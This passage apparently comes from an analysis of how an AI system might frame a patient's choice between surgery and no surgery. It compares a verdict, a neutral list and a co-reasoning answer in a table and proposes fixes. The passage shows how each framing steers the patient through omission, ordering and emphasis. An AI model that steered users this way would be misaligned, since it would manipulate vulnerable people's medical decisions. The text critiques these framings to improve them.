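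| Answer | Selection | Order | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict:** "I would have the operation. It should give you about another year, though the recovery is hard." | Leaves out the bag and the good months at home | The recommendation comes first, so he reads the rest as support for it | The gain is a number and the cost is a short clause |
| **Neutral list:** "Operation: about 18 months, three of them recovering, possibly a permanent bag. No operation: about six months, mostly at home." | Says nothing about what daily life with a bag is like | The operation comes first and looks like the normal course | Survival has exact figures, but "mostly at home" is vague |
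| **Co-reasoning:** "On Monday you said your garden matters most to you. Now you are leaning towards surgery. What has changed?" | Uses the garden and ignores the wedding | Asks him to defend his choice before giving him any facts | Turns "I love my garden" into "matters most" |

Of the three answers, the verdict shows most clearly which way it steers the user. The list looks the fairest, and the user is least likely to question it. The co-reasoning answer is the most personal, which makes its mistakes harder to resist because it presents them as the user's own words.

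Each answer is fairly easy to fix. The verdict should mention the bag and make clear that it puts time ahead of comfort. The list should describe an ordinary day under each option in as much detail as the survival figures, and the vendor can vary which option comes first. In the co-reasoning answer, the system should quote both of his remarks exactly, ask the same question whichever way he leans, and accept "I changed my mind" as a complete reply.

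These repairs still leave choices to whoever writes the assistant's instructions, such as which ordinary day to describe. The clinic could show the drafts to a few patients who had the operation and to the families of some who refused it, and ask them what is missing.
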